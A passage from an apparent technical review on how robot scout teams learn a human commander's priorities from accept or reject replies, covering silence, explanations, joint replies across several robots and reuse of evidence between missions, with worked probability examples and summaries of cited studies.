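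The 2021 results look more favourable to pragmatic learning, probably because those students could watch the learner's estimate change and were explicitly asked to teach it. The people in the data that Milli and Dragan used planned whole routes for a learner they never saw. A commander in the Scout Exploration Game is somewhere in between, because the learner reacts to every reply but the commander also has a mission to run. Until a study compares the two readings on accept or reject replies, the literal reading is the safer default. The pragmatic correction makes most sense when the commander can see what the robots believe and has time to think about how to change it.

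### What silence means

Outside the game, a proposal may get no answer, and the scout must decide whether the silence means anything. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, treat feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits. Some people reward good actions and ignore bad ones, so their silence is a mild "no", while others punish bad actions and ignore good ones, so their silence is a mild "yes". *Learning Something from Nothing*, which reports a series of user studies, describes both habits among real trainers.

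The effect on the running example can be large. Suppose the scout proposes the short detour, considers both commanders equally likely, and hears nothing.

| The commander's habit | Leaves out a "yes" | Leaves out a "no" | Devices first after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly approves aloud | 10% of the time | 70% of the time | 0.24 |
| Mostly objects aloud | 70% of the time | 10% of the time | 0.71 |
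| Equally likely to skip either | 40% of the time | 40% of the time | 0.50 |

Silence from the first commander lowers the probability that devices come first almost as much as a refusal would. Silence from the second commander raises it almost as much as an acceptance would. A scout that confused the two commanders would learn the opposite of what its commander meant.

Loftin and colleagues report that their algorithms learned simple tasks faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a number, with both human and simulated trainers. *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (Peng, Loftin and colleagues, 2015) reviews later work that applies the same idea to teaching robots language.

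Some recent systems fix the meaning of silence in advance. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model reviews its past conversations and labels each user's response as positive or negative. Under its instructions, the model counts simply moving on to the next stage as positive. This is a reasonable guess for a user who needs each stage to work before starting the next, but a worse one for a commander who has turned to another emergency.

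If a poor radio link loses half of all replies at random, silence from the first commander lowers the probability of "devices first" only to 0.43, instead of 0.24. A robot should therefore check that the link is working before it draws conclusions from silence. It can also look for other signs, such as the commander's non-verbal behaviour if the robots can see the commander. Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, is studying how robots could combine such behaviour with explicit feedback.

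### Choosing one kind of feedback over another

Commanders often have more options than accept and reject. If they can also halt a robot, take over its controls or draw a better route, the kind of feedback they choose is further evidence of their priorities. Jeon and colleagues call this choice the meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback, favouring kinds that tend to lead to good robot behaviour, and then picks a particular response of that kind. Each stage has its own consistency parameter.

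In one test, a simulated robot had to cross a grid to a goal, with lava in the way. A simulated person could either push the robot onto a different path or switch it off. In one layout, every available push sent the robot through lava, so the best choice was to switch it off. A robot that took into account that the person had passed over all the pushes became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, a push was the better choice, and the person's decision to leave the robot running was evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

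In both layouts, the robot that considered the unused options ruled out more wrong priorities than one that looked only at the feedback it received. Its advantage grew as the person chose more consistently between the two kinds of feedback.

If the commander also has a halt button, a plain "reject" would suggest that the plan was poor but not dangerous. The robot might then lower the weights that produced the plan without treating the area as off limits. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that effort complicates this kind of inference. A commander who never draws a better route may be happy with the robot's routes, or may just find drawing on a tablet too slow.

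Jeon and colleagues also tested a robot that misjudged how carefully the person chose the kind of feedback. If the person gave the choice at least some thought, it mattered little whether the robot overestimated or underestimated how much. If the person chose at random, the robot's estimates were much worse when it assumed the choice was deliberate. They conclude that it is safer to drop the assumption for such people, which agrees with Milli and Dragan's advice about teaching. But all the people in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show how carefully real commanders choose.

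### A platform for studying layered intent

A refusal can also be aimed at something other than the trade-off between goals. Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a simulator for search-and-rescue missions that separates an operator's intent into six levels, running from why to how:

| Level | In a rescue mission |
|---|---|
| Frames | what kind of situation this is |
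| Effects | the goals, such as rescuing a survivor |
| Values | trade-offs, such as the vehicle's safety against speed |
| Generic | standard plans, such as a search pattern |
| Implementation | steering, braking and accelerating |
| Physical | terrain, camera images and vehicle commands |

The scouts' four weights cover only the values level. A commander might refuse a detour because the scout chose the wrong search pattern, or because the mission has changed from clearing a route to finding a casualty. A scout that can change only its weights will misread either refusal.

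The simulator has one aerial vehicle and one ground vehicle, and it logs what the operator looks at, decides and does. Maben and colleagues describe one example mission. The operator spots a survivor through the ground vehicle's camera and drives towards them, but debris blocks the way. The operator backs off and decides not to call the aerial vehicle, to save time. After examining the debris and judging it dangerous, the operator steers around it slowly because stability now matters more than speed. Maben and colleagues assign each step on a timeline to one or more of the levels and mark points where the aerial vehicle might have offered help.

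Maben and colleagues list real-time inference of intent among the platform's capabilities, but their example shows only how to break down a mission. They report no user study or measure of how accurately the system identifies an operator's intent. The operator also drives the ground vehicle with a joystick, which gives a robot much more to interpret than accept or reject replies do. A Bayesian model that would estimate intent from the logs is still in development.

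## What the robots should tell the commander before asking

A commander can judge a plan only by what they can see of it, and a coloured line on a map doesn't show what a route is for. The reply models so far nevertheless assume that the commander and the scouts see the same features in a proposal. If the robots explain a plan first, the commander's understanding of it moves closer to theirs, and the reply becomes better evidence of the commander's priorities.

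Suppose the scout in the running example proposes the short detour, and a devices-first commander doesn't notice that it passes the half-explored circuit. The route then looks like a slow way to the destination, with a devices feature of 0.1 instead of 0.7. At β = 5, this raises the chance of a refusal from 13% to 55%. The scout doesn't know about the oversight, so a refusal still lowers its probability that devices come first from 0.5 to 0.15, even though this commander does put devices first. If a time-first commander would overlook the circuit too, a reply gives the scout only 0.05 bit of information about which type of commander it has, down from 0.31.

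The robots can fix this with one sentence ("this route investigates a circuit"). The commander may still refuse, but will now be judging whether the circuit is worth the time.

An explanation can also show the robots' current estimate of the commander's priorities, which helps a commander who is trying to teach them. If the scouts already weight devices at 0.9 and the commander wants 0.7, rejecting another devices-heavy plan may teach them the most, even though the commander likes the plan. The commander can't know this without seeing the estimate.

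### Three displays for the same scouts

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of explanations by giving three groups of students different displays in the Scout Exploration Game.

| Display | What it shows for each proposal | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | the route and which scout proposes it | Scout 1 proposes the blue route |
| Brief explanation | also the main benefit of the plan | The blue route is in the top 1% for saving time |
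| Full explanation | also the plan's gains and costs, and how the scouts' estimate of the priorities is changing | Scout 1 wants to save time at the expense of exploring and collecting resources |

The "top 1%" is a rank among the routes the scouts sampled, and it covers only one goal. In the running example, a brief explanation of the direct route would include only that it saves time, while the full explanation would also include that it ignores the circuit.

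The scouts build explanations from templates, which they fill in with the current plan and estimate. Some templates name a target, for example, and some include a "what if" comparison. After each round, the students rated how satisfied they were with what the scouts had told them, and the system used the ratings to choose the next template. It did this with a hidden Markov model, a method for tracking something that changes over time and can't be observed directly. Here the model tracked each student's current taste in explanations, using only the ratings.

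Some templates are shortened versions of messages the commander has already seen. A commander who has read the same reason five times probably doesn't need the whole sentence again. Yuan and colleagues borrowed this idea from research on chimpanzees, many of which come to start play by raising an arm in a stylised way that stands for the playful hit about to follow.

No group in the study received fixed templates, so the results can't show whether adapting the explanations helped. Satisfaction is also a questionable guide, because the explanation people like best may not be the one that improves their replies.

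### Comparing two rankings

To measure how well the scouts had learned the priorities, Yuan and colleagues ranked the four goals by their true weights and again by the scouts' estimate. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), which looks at every pair of goals and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / total number of pairs

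If the commander ranks four goals in the order devices, time, exploring, resources, and the scouts swap time and exploring, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of goals, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random guessing averages 0. When no goals are tied, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2.

Ties can lower this score even when a scout makes no mistakes. In the running example, a devices-first commander gives the other three goals the same weight, so only three of the six pairs have a true order. A scout that orders those three pairs correctly but ranks the tied goals arbitrarily scores 3 / 6 = 0.5 by the formula above. A common variant that corrects for ties would give 0.71. Some of the priorities in the game had tied goals, and the main paper doesn't mention how they were scored. A value below 1 may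 therefore be due partly to the measure and not only to the scouts' mistakes.

The rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the weights, which the planner depends on, so a good correlation doesn't guarantee good plans. Suppose the scout estimates 0.26 for devices, 0.25 each for time and resources, and 0.24 for exploring. It has correctly put devices first, but with these weights the gold run scores 0.50 and the full detour 0.48, so the scout goes after gold. The devices-first commander would score the gold run at 0.20 and the full detour at 0.73.

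### What the explanations changed

The participants were students at two University of California campuses who played in a web browser for course credit. They had to pass a test on the rules, which they could retake once, and then answer attention checks during the game.

| | Proposal only | Brief | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the screening (167) | 56 | 53 | 58 |
| Passed the attention checks (148) | 49 | 47 | 52 |
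| Analysed after removing outliers (135) | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Correlation between inferred and true priorities | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Average rounds played | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time, minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts learned the priorities much better from students who received explanations. The difference was clear a quarter of the way through the game and lasted to the end. The scouts planned and learned the same way in all three groups and never used the explanations as evidence, so the improvement must have come from the students' replies, which makes this the strongest result in the study.

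The correlations are less impressive. Yuan and colleagues write that the scouts in every group correctly ranked at least 60% of the goals' importance by the first quarter of the game. That figure matches a correlation of 0.2, which means that 60% of the pairs of goals are in the right order if there are no ties, compared with 50% for guessing. The best group's correlation of 0.5 corresponds to only 75%, or between four and five of the six pairs.

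Whether the explanations were brief or full made no significant difference to how well the scouts learned, but it did affect how well the students understood the scouts. Every two rounds, students set four sliders to guess the scouts' current estimate, and Yuan and colleagues compared these guesses with the real estimate. From the middle of the game onwards, students with full explanations guessed better than both other groups. Those with brief explanations overtook the proposal-only group only at the end. Students who saw only proposals were no better at guessing after 15 rounds than when they started, so watching the scouts' behaviour apparently taught them almost nothing about the scouts' priorities.

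Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons why understanding the scouts better didn't lead to better replies. The students may have had no attention left for the extra detail after reading three proposals and a map. Or they may not have needed it, since a round has only eight possible combinations of replies and a rough idea of the plans may be enough to pick the best one. Having so few possible replies also limits what a student can tell the scouts. A student who saw that the scouts' estimate for devices was 0.3 instead of 0.7 could correct it only by accepting or rejecting their next proposals. The sliders would have been a much better way to correct the estimate, but the scouts never received the slider answers.

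Full explanations were also slow. Dividing playing time by rounds gives about 81 seconds per round with proposals only, 82 with brief explanations and 120 with full ones, including the time every group spent on survey questions. Brief explanations improved the scouts' learning and added only about one second per round. Full explanations added almost 40 seconds without a detectable further gain in learning.

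The robots should therefore give a short reason by default, and the commander should be able to open the full account to check what the robots have inferred, for example before leaving them to work alone. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes the same trade-off across the field between simple signals, which are quick to interpret, and detailed ones, which give a more complete picture but take more mental effort.

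Explanations made no significant difference to trust, which Yuan and colleagues measured by asking students how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to cause harm. This is unusual, as Habibian and colleagues found in their review that communication generally raises trust or something close to it. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached the destination, so students in every group had little reason to distrust them. The result may not be bad, because the full explanations revealed an estimate that was often wrong, and a commander who sees this should be more careful about relying on the robots.

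### Limits of the 2022 study

The scouts read replies pragmatically in every group, so the study tests only the effect of the explanations. Yuan and colleagues left the effect on task performance for later work, though it is plausible that scouts with better estimates find better routes.

The method of removing outliers is a weakness because it selected participants partly by the outcome being measured. The researchers dropped students whose results on the alignment measures were unusually high or low at any point in the game, which removed four from the proposal-only group, two from the brief group and seven from the full group. If all seven had correlations of −0.33, for example, the full group's average before their removal would have been about 0.39 instead of 0.5. Removing extreme values also reduces the spread of the scores, which makes group differences appear more certain than they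 are. The gap between some explanation and none is probably too large to be a product of this rule, but the smaller differences are less certain.

Yuan and colleagues found that full explanations helped students understand the scouts better than brief ones, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.03 at three points in the game. They used the usual threshold of 0.05 for each test and don't mention any correction for running many tests, so this result is tentative. The evidence that full explanations helped more than none is much stronger, with p-values below 0.001.

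A more basic problem is that the students could read their priorities off the screen as percentages. If a student had a large weight on time and the scouts described a route as among the best for saving time, the student could accept it by matching the two labels, without looking at the map. Such replies would help the scouts rank the goals, which is what the correlation measures. But real commanders don't have their priorities written beside the map. A one-line reason may help them less, or it may help them more if it makes them think about a goal they had forgotten. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

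### Telling the commander what the robots are unsure about

The 2022 displays explain the robots' plan, while in *Asking Smarter Questions*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, the robot explains its uncertainty. Their robot arm first learns from demonstrations, such as a person showing it how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. People can't attend to everything at once, so the person might keep the cup well away from a laptop but move it too close to someone sitting nearby. The robot may then infer that distance from people doesn't matter.

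The method has four steps:

1. The robot sorts the features of the task into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It finds the poorly taught ones from statistical patterns in the demonstrations, using a technique from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers. To find the irrelevant ones, it asks a language model ten times about each feature and takes the majority answer.
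2. It corrects its belief about the weights. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the weights of the irrelevant ones are close to zero.
3. It shows the person two motions and asks which is better, choosing the pair with the highest information gain. Since most of its uncertainty is now about the poorly taught features, the two motions tend to differ on those.
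4. It adds a note that names the poorly taught feature and asks the person to focus on it.

The second step matters because a robot that is confidently wrong is unlikely to ask the questions that would correct it. A scout that assigns a 95% probability to devices coming first will calculate that it would learn little from proposing the full detour, so it will probably propose something else. If the 95% came from poor teaching, the scout may take a long time to discover the error. Returning the probability to 50% makes the detour worth proposing again.

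In the fourth step, the note also changes the reply model. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own consistency parameter, and they set all of these to the same value if there is no note. If there is one, they set the parameters of the unnamed features to zero, which assumes that the person ignored those features when answering.

### What the corrected belief and the note each contribute

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm in two settings, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying a cup of coffee. Each setting had four features that mattered and four that didn't. They scored the robot's chosen motions against the true priorities after different numbers of questions and with one or two features poorly taught, for 20 cases in total.

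Without the note, the corrected belief beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement, also without the note, was 30.8% after four questions, in one case where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. If the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it started at a disadvantage because it had thrown away good information.

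The note barely helped the simulated person. When two features were poorly taught, it made almost no difference to the corrected belief. When only one was, the robot's performance peaked early and then declined. Replies about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the others, and because the method limits the overall size of the weights, increasing the weight on the named feature reduces the others. The standard method performed worse with a note than without one.

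Real people responded very differently. Twelve participants answered questions about the coffee task under all four combinations of belief (corrected or uncorrected) and note (present or absent). Each combination had two tasks of ten questions, so each participant answered 80 questions.

| | No note | Note |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncorrected belief** | | |
| Learning after ten questions | baseline | better than baseline (p = 0.001) |
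| Workload (0 to 100) | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 |
| **Corrected belief** | | |
| Learning after ten questions | better than baseline (p = 0.003) | better than baseline (p < 0.001) |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 25.1 | 17.2 |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 3.00 | 2.08 |

The note alone helped about as much as the corrected belief alone, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants also found that the note made questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. They did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly. One participant found it easier to teach the robot after hearing what it was unsure about, while another preferred to balance the features without help. Choosing explanations only by how much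 people liked them, as with the 2022 templates, might have missed how useful the note was.

The simulation probably underestimated the note's benefit because the simulated person had unlimited attention. Without a note, that person already weighed every feature in every comparison, so directing them to one feature could only lose information. Real people miss things, and the note seems to have recovered more information from them than it lost. This is a good reason not to judge explanations by simulation alone.

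The user study is more favourable to the method than a real deployment would be. It had only twelve participants, although each served as their own comparison. Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features instead of having it diagnose them itself. The demonstrations came from a computer, and the experimenters told participants the four goals, including staying away from the laptop. Someone who knows this goal and reads a note that the robot is unsure about the distance to the laptop can pick the motion that stays farther away. As in the 2022 study, participants may have been matching a label to an instruction.

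### A note for the scouts

The scouts should not copy the note word for word. In the robot arm's task, a weight can be positive or negative, so a choice based on only one feature shows whether the person wants more or less of it. The scouts' weights are never negative. Every commander in the game likes devices at least a little, and a commander who followed a note to consider only devices would tend to accept any plan that investigated more of them.

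Only the short detour's 0.6 advantage on devices over the direct route would count. At β = 5, the devices-first commander would accept with probability 0.89 and the time-first commander with probability 0.57. The reply would provide 0.10 bit, compared with 0.31 bit if both commanders also weighed time, because a note that removes time from the comparison also removes the trade-off the scout wanted to learn about.

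A better note would name both sides of the trade-off: "We don't know how much delay a suspicious device is worth to you." It draws the commander's attention to the uncertain part of the estimate without dropping either side of the comparison. No published experiment seems to have tried this with accept or reject replies, but such a note would be easy to add to the brief explanation from the 2022 study.

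### Showing the interpretation before acting on it

Robots can also explain themselves after the commander has answered. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of drones and ground robots that collect and deliver items while a commander types instructions. A language model sorts each instruction into one of three types (a new task, a new obstacle or a change of priority) and extracts details such as coordinates. The interface shows the commander this interpretation and asks them to confirm it before the planner changes anything. If a detail is missing, the interface requests it. This always happens with an instruction such as "get that robot over there to handle it", because the language model has no information about where the robots are.

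In a test with 90 instructions, many of them deliberately vague, the language model identified the type correctly in 83. The seven errors all involved very ambiguous wording. For example, one instruction described a "new situation" that needed attention at certain coordinates, and the model classified it as an obstacle when it was meant as a new task. A commander who saw "new obstacle" on the screen could correct this before any robot changed course.

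Li and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, but it measured only how long the participants took to write instructions and how long the system took to respond. The language model took about two to four seconds to interpret an instruction to add a task. The study didn't measure how often people noticed a wrong interpretation, so the benefit of confirmation is still an assumption, though a reasonable one.

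The same idea would suit the scouts, because their interpretations of a commander's replies are much less certain than interpretations of a typed instruction. After the commander refuses the short detour, the scout's probability that devices come first falls to 0.15. Before acting on this, it could ask, "We now think devices matter little to you. Is that right?" Suppose commanders answer this question correctly nine times out of ten. If the commander says no, the probability rises to 0.61, and the scout turns back towards the circuit. Without the question, the scout would leave the circuit even if the commander put devices first and had refused only because they overlooked the circuit or wanted the full detour.

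Confirming every reply would double the number of questions, so the scouts should do it only when a reply changes the estimate a lot or is about to commit a robot to a very different plan. The confirming question also has to be specific, because a busy commander may approve a vague summary without thinking, just as they may approve a plan, and the robots would then treat a misreading as confirmed.

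## Replies to several robots at once

The calculations so far cover one reply to one scout. But in the Scout Exploration Game, the commander answers three proposals in each round, and the right answer to one scout can depend on what the others are about to do. For example, a commander who refuses a second visit to a device may care a lot about that device but think one visit is enough.

### Two scouts, one device

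Suppose two scouts both propose to visit the same device. Each visit loses 0.4 on time compared with the direct route. Visiting the device adds 0.6 on the devices feature, but only once, however many scouts go. The commander accepts the first scout's plan and rejects the second's.

Yuan and colleagues assume that the commander considers each proposal separately, so they multiply the probabilities of the individual replies. If each scout compares its own visit with no visit, both proposals are equivalent to the earlier short detour. At β = 5, a devices-first commander accepts each one with probability 0.87 and a time-first commander with probability 0.25. The probability of a yes followed by a no is then 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.11 for devices-first and 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 for time-first. These two replies therefore lower the probability that the commander is devices-first from 0.50 to 0.38.

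This is the wrong direction. A devices-first commander has good reason to answer this way, because the second visit takes time and adds nothing, while a time-first commander would prefer that neither scout go.

A joint reading avoids the mistake by treating the whole set of replies as a single choice:

probability of a set of replies = exp(β × (w · F(set))) / total of exp(β × (w · F)) over all possible sets

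F(set) stands for the expected features of the whole team's behavior after those replies. With two scouts, there are four possible sets. The table gives their features relative to both scouts taking the direct route.

| Replies | Time, devices | Chance, time first | Chance, devices first | Devices first afterwards, joint | Devices first afterwards, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject both | 0, 0 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
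| Accept only the first | −0.4, +0.6 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Accept only the second | −0.4, +0.6 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Accept both | −0.8, +0.6 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The joint reading raises the probability of devices first to 0.64, which is enough to change the plan. In the running example, the best plan is the middle route at 0.38 and the full detour at 0.64. Separate readings also overstate the evidence when the two replies agree, because they count one device twice.

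If the scouts' plans don't affect each other, the features of the team's plan are the sum of the features of the individual plans. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the joint formula gives the same answer as reading each reply separately. The answers can differ only when plans overlap or depend on each other.

### How much of this affects the 2022 scouts

The scouts in the 2022 study compare shortlisted joint plans that include a visit with those that leave it out. If the shortlist holds all four combinations and their formula averages them, the second scout still investigates the device in half of the plans without the first scout's visit. The first visit then seems to add only 0.3 on devices, and the mixed reply moves the probability that devices come first to 0.55. So the formula accounts for some of the overlap, by an amount that depends on the shortlist, but it can't represent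 how the commander's answer to one scout depends on the answer to the other.

The pragmatic correction compares all eight possible sets of replies, but it calculates each set's effect on the weights from the separate readings, so it repeats their mistake. In the example it adds nothing, because two yeses or two noes would have moved the weights equally far in opposite directions from where the mixed reply puts them.

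The example is deliberately extreme. The planner chooses plans for all three scouts together, so it should seldom send two of them to the same device. Partial overlaps, such as two scouts uncovering some of the same tiles, are harder to avoid.

Overlapping proposals also yield little information about the commander. On the joint reading, the two replies together provide 0.28 bit of information about which commander the scouts have, slightly less than the 0.31 bit from proposing a single visit. A devices-first commander scores one visit and two visits almost equally, which makes much of the reply noise. The scouts would do better to propose visiting the device once and use the other proposal to ask about something else.

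### One estimate for the whole team

The scouts also share a single estimate of the commander's priorities, so each learns from all 48 or so replies in a game instead of only its own 16. A shared estimate fails when the commander wants different things from different robots.

Suppose two scouts propose visits to two different devices, so their plans don't overlap. The commander accepts the armoured scout's plan and rejects the fast scout's, because the commander wants the fast one to press on to the destination. If the scouts share one estimate, the two replies nearly contradict each other and the estimate ends at 0.38. With separate estimates, the armoured scout's reaches 0.78 and the fast scout's 0.15, which matches what the commander meant.

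The robots can work out for themselves whether their plans overlap, but the commander would have to tell them whether they have different roles, because they can't infer this from one round of replies. If roles are likely to differ only slightly, a team could keep one shared estimate of the commander's priorities and add a small adjustment for each type of robot.

A shared estimate also depends on the radio link. The 2022 update is sensitive to the order of the replies, so a scout that loses contact and receives some of them late could end up with a different estimate from the others. It's safer for one machine to keep the estimate and broadcast it, or for every scout to store each reply with its time and the features of the plan it answered.

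### Larger teams

When the planner interprets the replies jointly, the number of possible sets of replies doubles with each added robot. There are 8 sets for three scouts, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. The planner has to simulate what the team would do after each set. It can reuse each simulation for every candidate set of priorities, since the features don't depend on the weights, but a million simulations per round is still far too many.

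In a large team, most robots are usually too far apart to affect each other. The planner can group robots whose plans interact into clusters, use the joint formula within each cluster, and multiply the results. Twelve scouts in four clusters of three need 4 × 8 = 32 sets instead of 4,096. To find the clusters, the planner could simulate each of the 66 pairs together and apart, and link any pair whose features together differ from the sum of their features apart. Clustering doesn't help if the mission ends only when the last robot arrives, because every plan then interacts with every other through the finishing time.

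Another option is to send one proposal per cluster. If twelve scouts are grouped into four clusters, the commander answers four proposals instead of twelve, and the single-reply formula works for each answer. But a rejection doesn't show which robot's part of the plan was wrong.

The extreme case is one plan for the whole team. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) applies this arrangement to two robot arms that dismantle electric-car batteries. The operator types what to remove, language models produce one ordered list for both arms, and the operator can check and change it before the arms move. A scout team that worked this way would have no combinations to consider, but it would learn at most one bit per round instead of three.

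The robots could also ask the commander to pick one plan from several. *Scaled Autonomy* (2019) models a similar choice, in which an operator picks which robot in a fleet to control, and uses these choices to learn how the operator judges where help is most useful. Picking one of twelve plans, or none, leaves 13 possible answers instead of the 4,096 combinations possible when the commander accepts or rejects each plan separately.

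The team can reduce the work to one calculation per robot by using the order of the replies. If the commander answers one scout at a time, the team only has to compare each reply with the situation created by the earlier ones. In the example, the commander first accepts a useful visit and then rejects a redundant one, which raises the probability of devices first to 0.70. If the rejection had come first, the commander would have been refusing a useful visit, and the probability would have fallen to 0.38, as before. The team will misinterpret the replies, however, if the commander reads all the proposals before answering any.

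### Tests with several robots

The closest tested system to a larger scout team seems to be a simulated fleet of boats. In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had five boats defend an island against five faster intruders. After each run, a labeller marked every defending boat as good or poor. A neural network learned to score the good boats above the poor ones from the same run, taking the other boats' paths into account for each score.

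The labels followed one of three rules: boats should stay inside a circle, avoid crossing each other's paths dangerously, or match up one to one with the intruders. The last rule is another form of the two-scouts problem, since a second boat chasing the same intruder adds little. Kim and colleagues also trained the network on labels for the whole team, which shows what is lost when each team gets only a single verdict.

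| | Circle | Crossing | One to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How often the network predicted the preference** | | | |
| One label per team | 99.9% | 80.6% | 84.0% |
| One label per boat | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| **Boats' compliance with the rule** | | | |
| Before further training | 67.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| After further training with boat labels | 72.4% | 45.0% | 59.9% |

Labels for the whole team were good enough when each boat could follow the rule alone, but clearly worse when the rule concerned how boats behave together. A commander's replies to one joint plan will probably have a similar weakness, at least for inferring preferences about how the robots share the work.

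The boats successfully defended the island between 85% and 90% of the time, about as often as before or slightly more. But when the training put too much weight on the labels, their success rate dropped to zero.

In this experiment, a script written by ChatGPT, rather than a person, applied each rule to label the boats, and the same script measured compliance afterwards. Each network trained on 10,000 runs, or about 50,000 boat labels, roughly a thousand times as many replies as a commander gives in the Scout Exploration Game. When Kim and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by less than five percentage points, though real people's mistakes are unlikely to be as random as these errors.

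In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that judging a whole team at once overloads people and leads to errors. They give each robot its own evaluator, who compares two stretches of activity and picks the one in which that robot contributed more to the common goal. The method learns a score for each robot and adds the scores. On benchmark tasks and a phone production line task, it performed about as well as training on the true reward.

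A lone commander doesn't have an evaluator for every robot, although Mu and colleagues allow simple automated rules to serve as evaluators. They prove that the team reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no robot can do better by changing only its own behaviour, but this doesn't guarantee that the team performs well. For example, if a circuit needs two scouts to investigate it, both staying away can be an equilibrium, because neither achieves anything by going alone.

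*O-MAPL* (2025) trains teams directly from comparisons between recorded runs, without learning a separate score first. It starts from the premise that methods for one robot don't simply extend to several robots whose behaviour depends on each other. None of these systems learns one commander's priorities from accept or reject replies during a mission. There appears to be no published test of that with a team larger than the three scouts in the 2022 game.

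### A new mission or a new commander

A few dozen replies are expensive enough that robots should reuse them where they can. What they can keep depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Keep | Learn again |
|---|---|---|
| Only the map | weights, β, habits of reply | features of each plan |
| The mission | β, habits of reply, some of the evidence about weights | the rest of the weights |
| The commander | planner, list of goals, records of earlier commanders | weights, β, habits of reply |

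If the priorities stay the same, evidence from one task carries over to others with no extra work. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) describes this as passive learning. An answer about one route rules out some sets of weights for every other route too. For example, what a yes to the short detour showed about devices and time also applies on the next map.

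Priorities often change with the mission, though. In the Scout Exploration Game they *are* the mission. A team should therefore carry over only part of its confidence:

new starting probability = (1 − r) × old probability + r × default probability

where r is the chance that the priorities have changed. Suppose the scouts finish a mission 95% sure that devices come first, the default is 50%, and priorities change between missions one time in five. They should start the next mission at 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. This small reduction has a large effect if the commander now puts time first. After two refusals of the short detour, scouts that began at 0.86 are down to 0.16, while scouts that kept the full 0.95 are still at 0.36.

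Priorities can also drift during a mission. A simple way to track them is to multiply the weight of every old reply by a fixed factor after each round. With a factor of 0.9, a reply loses half its weight in six to seven rounds. If the priorities haven't changed, this wastes evidence. After 16 rounds, 48 replies count for only as much as about 24 at full weight.

There seems to be no published rate for discounting old accept or reject replies. A team with records of past missions could try several discount factors and keep the one that best predicts each next reply. When the commander announces a change of priorities, the robots should act on the announcement instead of waiting for newer replies to outweigh the old ones.

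An unannounced change in preferences is hard to distinguish from carelessness. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of a user choosing how a car should respond when another car pushes in front. The user first prefers to slow down, gets frustrated, and in a later question prefers to block the other car. A method that assumes fixed preferences treats the second answer as noise. The proposed remedy is for each question to cover a sequence of linked situations, so that the change happens within one question and the robot can learn what triggers it.

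Replies can also change because the commander is still learning the task. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) finds that assuming fixed behaviour makes inference worse when the person is learning. It also finds that people who are learning can reveal more about their preferences than experts do, provided the machine models the learning. Scouts should therefore give a new commander's first replies a lower β rather than discard them.

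All of this is easier if the robots store the replies as well as the weights they inferred. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes that an agent keep an explicit memory of a user's preferences, which it can add to and revise as the preferences drift. A scout team would need almost no space to store 50 replies and the features of the plans, and could reinterpret them later with a different β or fading factor.

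### Starting with a stranger

The previous commander's weights are a poor starting point for a new commander, but the records of many earlier commanders are useful. Huang, Luo and Liu (2021), in *Meta Preference Learning for Fast User Adaptation in Human-Supervisory Multi-Robot Deployments*, used a variety of operators to train five simulated drones searching an earthquake site. About 20 volunteers helped define aggressive, medium and reserved styles of operator. The researchers generated about 20,000 simulated operators from these styles and trained a neural network on them so that it would need only a few corrections to adapt to any new operator.

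The operator could ask for more, less or no change in four settings, such as flying speed and distance from obstacles. Each correction lasted 12.6 steps on average, 42% fewer than the 21.9 for a network without this training, though that network's corrections varied widely, with a spread of 17 steps. A full set of four instructions can carry up to 6.3 bits, so a commander who can only accept or reject would need many more rounds to convey as much.

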